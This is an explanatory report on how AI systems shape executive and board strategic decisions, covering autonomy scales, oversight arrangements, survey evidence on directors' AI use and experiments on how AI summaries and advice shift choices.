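# AI systems' influence on executive strategic decisions: from decision support to delegated authority

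## What does it mean to support, recommend or take a decision?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may summarise a market report for a company's executives or board, list options, recommend one, or act by itself within limits that someone has set. These uses differ in how much influence over the outcome passes from people to the system. The difference is easy to miss because, in most of these uses, an executive still approves the final decision. Researchers in management and engineering were studying this problem decades before people could converse with computers, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

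### Strategic and operational decisions

*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt, 1976) holds that an organisation has made a decision once it commits itself to a particular action, which normally ties up some of its resources. The decision is strategic if the action, the resources or the precedent it sets is important. The idea of commitment has held up well. A board that is discussing whether to leave a country has not decided to leave until it commits to doing so, for example by giving notice on its leases there. Importance is a weaker test, since people disagree about it and often recognise it only afterwards. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) proposes interdependence instead, so that a decision is strategic if it depends on the firm's other current choices, on what other economic actors do, and on future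 choices. Van den Steen's *A Formal Theory of Strategy* starts from a related idea, defining strategy as the smallest set of choices that can guide all the others.

These definitions overlap enough to support a working definition. A strategic decision commits major resources or sets an organisation's direction. It is also hard to reverse, and its results are slow to appear. An operational decision is a frequent choice within an existing strategy, such as setting a price, placing an order or choosing a staffing level.

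Strategic decisions are hard to score, for humans and machines alike, partly because there are so few of them. A firm needs about 190 independent decisions with known results to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time by luck, at the usual statistical thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real difference). Software that reprices thousands of products can supply those in a day. An executive team that makes four large choices a year would need almost fifty years, and its choices would not be independent.

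Feedback on strategic decisions is also slow and noisy. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar et al., 2024) lists this among the difficulties of making them, along with high stakes, ambiguity and novelty. By the time a new store format turns a profit or fails to, interest rates may have changed and a rival may have opened nearby, which makes it hard to judge the decision by its result.

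A closed store produces no more sales figures, so nobody learns whether it would have recovered. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes strategic judgement as having no objectively correct answer at the time of choice. It also reports an argument from sceptics of AI in strategy that the action itself shapes the outcome. If word gets out that a store is on a closure list, its best staff may leave and its sales may fall, which would make the forecast that put it on the list look right.

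A firm cannot build trust in a strategic system the way it builds trust in an operational one. It can let software reorder stock, check the error rate after a month, and then extend or withdraw the permission. Decisions to close stores don't produce a comparable record, at least not in time to be useful. The firm can instead examine how such a decision was made, which requires separating it into its parts.

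### The stages of a decision

In 1960, Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, divided decision-making into three phases, which he called intelligence, design and choice. Intelligence, in the military sense, means searching the environment for conditions that call for a decision. Design means inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one. Carrying out the decision and reviewing it can be added as fourth and fifth stages.

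Real decisions do not follow these phases in order. Simon himself warned that each phase contains smaller decisions with phases of their own. Mintzberg and his co-authors found a messier process with seven routines, which the overview *strategic decision making* lists as recognition, diagnosis, search, design, screening, evaluation and choice, and authorisation. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) later questioned whether organisational decisions are identifiable, separable events. Many are not, as when a store closes because three successive managers declined to fix the roof. The phases are still a good checklist for working out who contributed what, even when nobody can say when the decision was made.

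Authorisation belongs as a separate item in the list of seven because the people who work out a choice in a large company are often not the people who approve it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) relies on the same distinction between forming a judgement and authorising it. It also emphasises whose goals an AI system's assessment serves and who can dispute the assumptions behind it. An executive who only authorises a choice may never have dealt with those goals or assumptions.

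An AI system can therefore dominate one stage while a person keeps another. A chief executive may choose freely among three plans, but if a system picked those three out of two hundred, it has already rejected the other 197. A system has even more influence when it finds the problems. If software flags "underperforming stores" each quarter, the executive team will spend its meeting on stores and may never ask whether the warehouse is the real trouble. The reverse split exists too. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) describes cases in which finding the problem is hard but designing and choosing a solution is fairly easy. For these, it suggests that people and the computer search for the problem together and that the computer do the rest.

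Experiments outside business show that how a task is split between person and computer can itself affect performance, workload and understanding of the situation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber varied which parts of a simulated control task a computer took over. When human and computer generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. When the computer selected among the options, operators had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. The control task gave quick feedback and was very different from a board's work, so the particular results may not carry over. They are still evidence against assuming that sharing a stage of a decision between person and machine always works better than giving it to one of them.

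### From decision support to levels of automation

When Gorry and Scott Morton wrote, companies had spent fifteen years buying a great many computers, with little effect on how managers made decisions. They argued that the effort had gone into the wrong kinds of decisions. To show this, they combined Simon's distinction between structured decisions (repetitive, with a known procedure) and unstructured ones (novel, with no known procedure) with Robert Anthony's distinction between strategic planning, management control and operational control. Most computing work supported structured operational control, while most of the decisions senior managers cared about were unstructured.

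The grid also shows that some strategic decisions can be calculated. Gorry and Scott Morton put the location of factories and warehouses under structured strategic planning, because the economics largely determine the answer and a model can work it out. They classed mergers and new products as unstructured. They also classed some operational decisions, such as scheduling jobs on machines, as unstructured, because no good automatic method existed at the time.

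For unstructured decisions, they proposed systems that help a manager think. They doubted that more data would help much, because they thought managers mostly needed better ways to process what they already had. The field that grew from this idea became known as decision support, in which the system supplies information, analysis or options and a person chooses.

They also observed that the line between structured and unstructured decisions shifts. Reordering stock had once required a highly skilled, well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They did not expect this to displace managers, because they thought ten more problems would be waiting for every one solved. This prediction leaves open who would handle the new problems.

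*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an engineering study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. In the widely used later wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, a full set of alternatives at level 2, a few alternatives at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

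Sheridan writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a response to the popular notion that systems were either automated or not. The original paper didn't offer it as guidance for design, but people used it that way anyway. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens fixed its largest defect, that a single number had to describe a whole system. They split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. A system might then score high on analysis and low on action, as much of the software in executive offices would today.

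Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the repair was enough, arguing that frameworks of this kind have questionable predictive value and contribute little to the design of highly automated systems. Their objection applies to using a level number to predict how well people and machines will perform together, but less to using levels to describe who does what.

The scale has another weakness that matters more for questions of authority. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other on the scale but changes the kind of role the human has. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. If an executive is on holiday and doesn't respond, the decision is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

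Baum and Laux use this break to define two terms that many writers use loosely. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, which works like a gate. A human is on the loop if the system produces output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it, like a switch. On-the-loop control comes in three forms:

- real-time monitoring, with the power to intervene before a decision takes effect;
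- periodic review, which can correct future decisions but not those already made;
- limits set in advance, which the person can revise after seeing how the system behaves.

One person can be in the loop for some decisions and on it for others.

### Scales for AI agents

AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, have prompted new scales of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement, and they base five levels on the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's capability, they take one agent through all five, keeping the same model, tools and request for research on the economic effects of generative AI.

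At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. Feng and colleagues put "copilot" products at this level. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who drafts a plan and divides the tasks with the agent, and who can take over any of them. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. At level 4, the user is an approver who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

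The roles of consultant and approver are closer than they sound, because in both the agent puts a question to a human. In the worked example, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while the level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks for confirmation. Only the level 3 agent invites the human to think. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4, along with getting an agent to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

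They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act, including the tools an agent has. A program that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. An agent that can access the company's bank account but asks before every payment is the opposite case. A board can set separate limits on autonomy and agency.

Companies have begun to borrow such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a firm's internally built agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for more rigorous governance at higher levels. But the same level number can mean different things on different scales, so a supplier who tells a board that its product is "level 3" has said little unless it also names the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, sets out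 several scales, including one on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is AI as a collaborator. Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role instead, with the human as a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

### Four arrangements

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, human or machine. In a company, the analyst who types a request, the executive who wants the answer and the board that must approve the result may be three different parties. It therefore helps to describe arrangements by who performs each part of the decision. Four such arrangements recur in business use.

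| Arrangement | Who frames the problem | Who proposes | Who chooses | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (conversational decision support) | People | People, with options from the AI on request | People | People | People, at any step |
| Recommendation system | People set the goal; the system's design fixes how to measure it | AI proposes a specific choice | People accept, change or reject it | People, or software after approval | People, by withholding approval |
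| Conditional autonomy | People set the goal and the limits | AI | AI within the limits; people in the cases it refers to them | AI within the limits | People who monitor it, if they intervene in time |
| Delegated authority | People set the mandate; AI frames the problems within it | AI | AI, for the whole class of decisions | AI, or staff on its instruction | Whoever granted the authority, by revoking it |

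Suppose a retailer with 400 stores is losing money and has to decide which of them to close.

With a copilot, the chief executive asks for a summary of store accounts and lease terms, then asks what would happen if the company closed every store that loses cash. The executive team debates the answer and writes the list of stores to close. The AI influences the decision through the figures it includes and leaves out. That influence can be considerable, but anyone in the room can ask for other information.

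A recommendation system gives the team a list of 23 stores. The team removes three and approves twenty. People still choose, but they start from the system's answer and discuss exceptions to it. The list also depends heavily on what someone chose to measure months earlier. If the system counts only sales at the till, it will undervalue a store where customers mostly collect online orders, and an executive who checks the arithmetic on all 23 stores will not find that mistake.

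Under conditional autonomy, the board lets the system end a lease by itself if the store has lost money for eight quarters in a row, the exit cost is below a set sum and another branch is within ten kilometres. The system may do this up to five times a year and must refer every other case to the property director. No executive considers store number 212 individually. The board makes the strategic choice when it sets the rule, and each closure under the rule is close to an operational decision. Baum and Laux describe a matching change in oversight, from asking whether a particular decision was acceptable to asking whether the limits on the system's decisions are adequate. The property director is in the loop for referred cases and on the loop for the rest.

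With delegated authority, the board gives an AI agent charge of the whole store estate, under a budget and a profit target. The agent decides whether to close stores, shrink them or renegotiate rents, and it instructs the lawyers. The board reads a quarterly report and can end the mandate whenever it likes. It cannot get back a lease that the agent surrendered in the spring. For decisions that are costly to reverse, the power to stop a system is worth much less after it has acted than before, and periodic review of closures is mostly review of things already done. (Whether the law would let a board give such a mandate is a separate matter.)

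### Formal and real authority

In all four versions the board keeps formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right.

Formal and real authority can lie with different parties in any row of the table, as economists have modelled for bosses and subordinates. If the retailer's executives approve every list unchanged, and would have approved a bad one just as readily, they hold formal authority over closures but very little real authority. They are still in the loop, since nothing closes without their signature. Baum and Laux argue that requiring someone's approval click does not make that person an effective overseer. A well-prepared person on the loop may provide better oversight than a perfunctory one in it. The table therefore cannot show whether human control is genuine, meaning that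 a person's judgement affects the outcome, or only nominal. Establishing that requires tests of what people do.

Executives do not gain real authority each time they reject a recommendation. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* accepts that experience can supply information a model lacks, but argues that confidence or intuition alone does not justify rejecting an accurate recommendation. A team that removes three stores from the list because the chief executive grew up near them has exercised control but has not necessarily improved the decision.

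### Why the order is not a law of progress

As AI improves, firms can choose from more of the four arrangements, but they need not choose the one with the most autonomy. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* links higher autonomy to advancing capability, and no sensible firm delegates to a system that cannot do the work. Feng and colleagues, however, treat autonomy as a design decision, and a very capable agent can still have to ask before every step. They think level 1 is well suited to high-stakes work that calls for expertise, and level 4 to large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. On that advice, a company might use its best system as a copilot to the board and a much simpler one to reorder stock.

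Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can make results worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to follow. In such a case, keeping a person in the loop makes the decision slower and less accurate. A firm can find out whether this is happening when feedback is fast, but it usually cannot for strategic decisions. It therefore has to choose an arrangement on other grounds, such as how reversible the action is and who will have to answer for it.

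In practice, firms skip stages. In Gorry and Scott Morton's account, a formula replaced the stock managers, with no conversational assistant in between. Firms also mix arrangements, because arrangements are best chosen for each class of decision and a company has many classes. The retailer could use a copilot to debate whether to shrink, a recommendation system to draw up the list, and conditional autonomy to serve notice on the landlords.

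Firms can also take back decisions they have delegated. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and these would need renewing whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Similarly, a company's closure rule that made sense when every lease ran for ten years may be reckless once half of them run for two, and the board that wrote the rule can take back the decision.

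## How much do executives and boards use AI now?

Most company directors and senior executives now use AI in their own work at least occasionally, mainly to prepare for meetings. There is far less evidence on how often an AI system's recommendation enters a formal decision, and nobody has measured how often it changes one.

Surveys tend to group together four uses of AI: a director asking a chatbot a question, AI writing or summarising board papers, an AI recommendation forming part of a formal process, and an AI system deciding without anyone's approval. A retailer choosing which stores to close could truthfully answer "yes, we use AI" in any of these cases.

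### Lloyds and the 49%

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, according to the *Fortune* article *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and help reduce human bias. Lloyds's corporate governance director described the work more modestly, telling Retail Banker International (2026) that the bank was "trialling" AI tools to prepare better for discussions. Both accounts describe decision support, and neither describes a decision that the AI changed.

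Birchall also reports more combative uses. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal, so no director has to play devil's advocate against colleagues. The article names neither company, and its main source on such uses is Brian Stafford, head of Diligent, which sells software to boards. The stories are plausible, since anyone with a chatbot could do the same, but they don't show how common the practice is.

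Board Intelligence, which supplies the Lloyds tool and sells software and advice to boards, also produced the figure that the press has quoted most. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the company's own release, describes a survey of 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, at organisations with revenues above £50 million. Of these, 84% said their boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led and which should be AI-led. In Birchall's article, 49% of directors say their board is reviewing which decisions humans should keep as AI improves.

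Other outlets made stronger claims about the 49% as they repeated the figure. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) says that these respondents had reached the "implementation stage", but explains this as actively discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate. Another 34% had discussed AI without proposing any specific change, and 15% had left the matter to management. Board Stewardship's *Four In Five U.K. Boards Assess AI’s Role In Corporate Decision-Making* says that the 49% have moved beyond discussion and are "implementing AI in decision-making processes". But the 49% would include a board that reviewed the question and decided to delegate nothing. Even having discussed AI may not indicate much, since 98% of respondents to the same survey said that their boards were discussing quantum computing.

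### Personal use of chatbots

The best figures on executives' own AI use come from a survey independent of software vendors. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms the same questions, using panels run by the central banks of the US, the UK and Germany and by an Australian university. In a typical working week, 28% of respondents said they didn't personally use AI at all, 41% used it for up to one hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. The average was about an hour and a half, or 3% of a fifty-hour week.

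Chief executives used AI more often than finance chiefs did. In the UK, the share of executives who did not use it fell from 45% to 25% between early 2025 and the following winter, so use is probably higher in late 2026. The panels cover firms of many sizes, including German businesses with a single employee, so many of these executives run firms much smaller than Lloyds.

Surveys of directors cover board work instead. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) produced one, *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026), and Kragh's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (2026) describes its sample and partners. Two American companies that sell board software have reported higher numbers. Diligent's research arm worked with a trade publisher on the survey in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, and Diligent's competitor OnBoard published its *2026 Board Effectiveness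 Survey* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Sponsor's interest | Use reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | Central banks and universities; none in board software | 72% use AI in a typical working week |
| NHH | 777 Norwegian board members | Early 2026 | University, with Orgbrain (board software) and KPMG | 75% use AI in board work in some form |
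| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | Published July 2026 | Diligent sells board software | 82% used generative AI for board work in the past six months |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals | Closed 1 June 2026 | OnBoard sells board software | 92% of directors used AI for board work in the past six months |

The vendors have an obvious interest in these results. Diligent's page about its survey, Schindlinger (2026), in *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight*, carries an advertisement for a product called "AI Board Member", and OnBoard's *Most boards have no AI policy* ran in *Fortune* as paid content. But the university's 75% is not far below the vendors' figures, so the claim that most directors have tried AI is probably sound. (The Norwegian sample may lean towards enthusiasts too, as it was recruited partly through Orgbrain and LinkedIn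 groups.)

The wording of the survey questions probably matters more than who paid for the surveys. A survey covering the past six months counts a director who asked ChatGPT one question as a user, along with one who consults it before every vote. When NHH asked how often respondents used AI for board work, only 19% said weekly or more. Diligent and Corporate Board Member report a rise from 66% in September 2025 to 82%, but the size of that rise is uncertain. The second figure comes from 104 respondents, so its margin of error would be about seven points either way even if the directors had been a random sample.

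### Use that the company doesn't know about

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a March and April 2026 survey of company secretaries and in-house lawyers at 92 public and 14 private companies, run with their professional body, the Society for Corporate Governance. Among public-company respondents, 71% did not know whether their board had used AI in meeting-related work over the past six months, although people in these roles organise board meetings and circulate the papers.

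The most likely explanation for the gap between that answer and the directors' own 82% is that directors use AI privately. The Norwegian survey supports this. Publicly available services such as ChatGPT were by far the most common tools among its respondents, with 43% paying for individual accounts and 40% using free versions. Some entered financial, strategic and legal information into these tools. In the Deloitte survey, 47% of public companies did not expressly support the use of AI in board work, which gives directors who use it anyway a reason not to disclose it.

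The vendors' figures on written rules are fairly consistent with the others. Corporate Board Member found that 54% of directors had no guidance on using AI at their company, and OnBoard reports that 60% of directors who use it sit on boards without a formal AI policy. Deloitte found no board-specific policy at 51% of public companies and 73% of the few private ones. In Norway, more than four in five board members had no formal guidelines.

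Where companies have rules, they mostly cover confidentiality, permitted tools and legal records. Only 8% of public companies in the Deloitte survey, about six of the 72 that answered, told directors to have a person review AI output or check its sources and accuracy. The rules therefore do little to stop directors from relying on a wrong summary, which is the risk that matters most for decisions.

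### AI in board papers

Boards use AI most often for preparation. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that for now AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. In Norway, 43% of respondents used it to draft communications, 40% to read ahead and summarise board materials, and 39% for notes. American directors most often reported using AI to learn about unfamiliar technical topics, prepare for discussions, compare their company with its peers and summarise board papers, according to Morrison (2026), in *AI*.

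These surveys mainly cover how directors use board papers after receiving them, but the people who write the papers use AI too. Comments from Deloitte's respondents suggest that some of the reported "board use" was management or governance staff using AI to prepare the materials. A paper on closing stores may pass through AI twice, once when an analyst drafts it and again when a director asks for a one-page version. If either step drops an inconvenient paragraph about online orders, directors may vote without having seen it, and a survey of directors would not detect the omission.

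In the Irish Examiner's *AI skills vary among Irish business chiefs* (2026), 76% of the directors surveyed said that AI summaries should supplement rather than replace their own reading of board papers. This is an opinion about good practice and may not describe what directors do when the papers are long and time is short.

### Recommendations and decisions without approval

There is little evidence on whether AI recommends strategic choices. In Norway, 19% of respondents had used AI for strategic scenario planning and 20% for risk assessment, about half the share who had used it for summaries. Among 33 large companies in the Deloitte survey, 12% (about four companies) reported that the board had used AI to support its work on strategy. None of the 23 mid-sized companies did. Most respondents were unsure, so the true numbers could be higher. These questions also cover any kind of help with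 strategy, from listing discussion points to recommending the sale of a division.

Sherpany, another seller of board software, asked dealmakers a more direct, though hypothetical, question about AI recommendations. Of those surveyed, 22% said they would follow an AI recommendation on whether to sign a deal, while 45% wanted that decision to remain entirely human. McEnteggart says some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. She gives no names or numbers, but if that is accurate, AI tipped a formal decision in those cases.

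No survey in this group measures how many strategic decisions AI systems make without approval. A few experiments have let AI run small businesses, and a few boards have given an AI system a seat, which the head of board practice at the search firm Odgers calls "very uncommon". Outside these cases, directors say they don't want AI to make such decisions. In the Norwegian survey, every type of board and user reported low comfort with AI as a decision-maker, including those with the most training.

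Surveys of boards, however, may miss decisions delegated to software further down the company. When a retailer's board sets a rule for ending certain leases and a system applies it, for example, the directors may not think of each store closure as a decision.

### Political leaders and their chatbots

There is a better public record of politicians' use of chatbots than of company directors' use, partly because journalists can demand documents. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered the information in August 2025, when he told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He asked what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" (quoted in Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*).

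Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that relying on AI for simple things leads to overconfidence in it, and that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister put no sensitive information into the tools and used them only for a rough idea. Both could be right. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible way to use a chatbot, but the public cannot tell whether an answer ever influenced him. Later that month, Sweden's deputy prime minister apologised for using an AI-fabricated quotation in a speech (OECD, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, 2025).

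In March 2025, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain a rarer kind of evidence, the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports that he asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, and which podcasts he should appear on. ChatGPT answered the small-business question with a ten-point list of barriers, according to *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025). Kyle's department said the chatbot did not replace advice from officials. The records show exactly what he asked, which no survey does, but not whether any of the ten points made it into policy.

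### Why nobody knows how many decisions AI has changed

Nearly all the figures on AI use by executives and boards are self-reported. AI is fashionable and admitting ignorance of it is awkward, so a director who wants to look up to date may count a single experiment as "use". In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 75% of board members rated their knowledge of AI as level with or ahead of their peers', while nearly 40% of chief executives said that boards lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy.

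Leaders also have reasons to play down their use of AI. In November 2026, newspaper photographs showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that Burnham writes "most of his own speeches" (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*). It added that the suggestions had not been used, but did not say who had written the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). Without the photographs, the public would probably never have heard about it. An executive whose staff use AI in the same way on a strategy paper could truthfully deny using it.

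Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) describes a study that does not rely on self-report. Researchers in Sweden and Scotland trained software to distinguish parliamentary motions written before chatbots existed from AI-written versions of the same texts. When they tested it on a large number of Swedish motions from 2021, it made one mistake. It found at least one AI-assisted paragraph in 9.4% of motions from the 2025–26 session, up from 1.7% three years earlier, and none of their authors had disclosed using AI. Outsiders cannot repeat the study on companies because board papers are confidential, but a company could do so with its own archive.

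Detecting AI in a text would still not show that it influenced the decision. No figure exists for the share of strategic decisions that AI has changed, and none of these surveys could produce one. Yotzov and colleagues found that about nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over three years, but AI could lead a company to make a different acquisition without affecting either. Measuring the change would require knowing what the executives would have chosen without AI. A board could estimate this in part by having each director write down a provisional choice before anyone opens the tool, then comparing those notes with the vote. The comparison would still miss any influence AI had already had through the board papers.

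## How does AI advice change what executives decide?

Researchers can estimate what people would have chosen without AI by giving some people AI advice, giving others none or a different kind, and comparing their choices. Few of these experiments have involved executives, and most use small, artificial tasks. They still show that advice can influence a choice in several ways, whether or not the advice is good, and that some of these effects begin before anyone reads a recommendation.

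### What a summary leaves out

An executive who reads a summary of a 60-page lease review sees only what the summary kept. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how large language models alter a text when they condense it. Four models summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and another model labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. The researchers also compared each summary with each third of its original, and found that about 6% of summaries were noticeably closer to the opening third than to the middle.

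A later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, puts these figures at 26% and 10% and adds a test on people. Those who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for those who read the original reviews, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*. But only 70 people took part, and MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as negative reviews that had become positive. The 32-point gap therefore reflects the effect of badly distorted summaries, and typical summaries would probably have a much smaller effect.

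The direction of the slant also varies. When Alessa and colleagues studied AI summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should discourage buyers. Quan and Shen found a positive slant in AI summaries of reviews for 905 hotels, although Holtz, discussing the paper at a conference, asked whether the result would hold if sentiment were measured differently. The models that Alessa and colleagues tested, such as GPT-3.5, are much weaker than those executives use now, so a company can't assume that its own summaries have the same error rate or slant.

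Readers can find what a summary omits only by checking the source. A company secretary could pick a few board papers each quarter, ask a colleague who has not seen the summaries to list the five facts in each paper that matter most to the decision, and count how many the summaries kept. One of the more effective remedies that Alessa and colleagues tried was to have the model summarise the beginning, middle and end of a document separately and then join the three summaries.

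### Which options appear, and how they are worded

Adding an option to a list can change which of the others people choose, even when nobody would pick the new one. Marketers use this effect by adding a "decoy", an inferior option that makes a similar one look like a bargain. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online experiment by the behavioural research company BIT, included a decoy among its tests on 3,793 British and American adults. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription at the same high price.

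The decoy made the expensive bundle more popular among people who had to consult a chatbot before answering, but not among people who had no AI. BIT looked into why and found that the chatbot could correctly identify the decoy, warn that it pushed people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

For a retailer deciding which stores to close, a decoy might be a plan that costs as much as another but achieves less. Removing it shouldn't change how the other plans rank, so an executive can test the AI's advice by deleting the weakest option and asking again in a fresh session. This test won't reveal good options that were never on the list. To find those, the team has to write down its own options before it sees the AI's.

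AI systems can also give different advice when the same choice is described differently, which is called a framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this by asking models to choose between a safe option and a gamble. The models chose the safe option more often when it was described in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. Letting them read more information first rarely brought the difference below ten percentage points, and for two models it stayed between 28 and 66 points. However, the paper cites research by Ge and colleagues (2026) in which models that reason step by step were largely insensitive to such wording. The retailer could check its own system by asking about a plan that "keeps 300 of 400 stores" and then about one that "closes 100 of 400".

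### The first number

Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on the estimates people make after seeing it. When the number comes from an adviser, researchers often express the pull as a weight:

weight on advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − own first estimate)

Suppose the property director expects the closures to save £4 million, the AI forecasts £8 million, and the director settles on £6 million. The weight is then 0.5. It would be 0 if the director had ignored the AI and 1 if the director had adopted its figure.

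AI advice also influences experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and later with an AI estimate in view. In their final answers, they gave roughly half the weight to the AI's estimate and slightly more to their own. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their answers better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

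A weight of 0.5 on AI advice can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates is usually more accurate than relying on one. If the AI is the better forecaster, its advice should get more weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, found that participants kept some weight on their own first view even though the AI was often more accurate than people. An executive's own first estimate also acts as an anchor. Overconfidence may distort the result by shaping that estimate and affecting how firmly the executive holds on to it.

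AI advice can also weaken anchors that come from elsewhere. BIT asked participants how many babies are born in the United States each day, after showing them either 100 or 50,000 and telling them the number was random. (The true figure is about 9,900.) The higher number raised the median answer by about 24,000 among people without AI, but by about 2,000 among those who had to consult the chatbot. The chatbot could help because the birth rate is on record, unlike next year's profit from a new store format.

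Two of BIT's other tests are closer to what boards do. People tend to stick with a plan because they have already spent money on it (the sunk cost fallacy), as a retailer might with a failing store it has just refitted. Consulting the chatbot cut this effect from 29 percentage points to 16. People also tend to abandon a sound choice after one unlucky result, and the chatbot cut that effect from 32 points to 10. However, only 70% of the people who had to consult the chatbot finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI, so those who remained in the AI group may have been more patient or more interested. When participants later worked on similar problems without the chatbot, those who had used it did no better than those who had not.

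Researchers can calculate how much weight people give an AI's advice only if people write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used this order in a game where participants acted as city managers. They made a forecast, could then receive advice, and submitted a final forecast. A finance team could do the same for one planning round with almost no extra effort. If it also withheld the AI's figure from half the team until the final estimates were in, it could see how much of the change came from the AI and how much from thinking again.

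### Confident, detailed prose

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received AI advice were more confident in their own decisions when the system expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. The difference was modest, about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice came with an explanation, and of what type, made no detectable difference.

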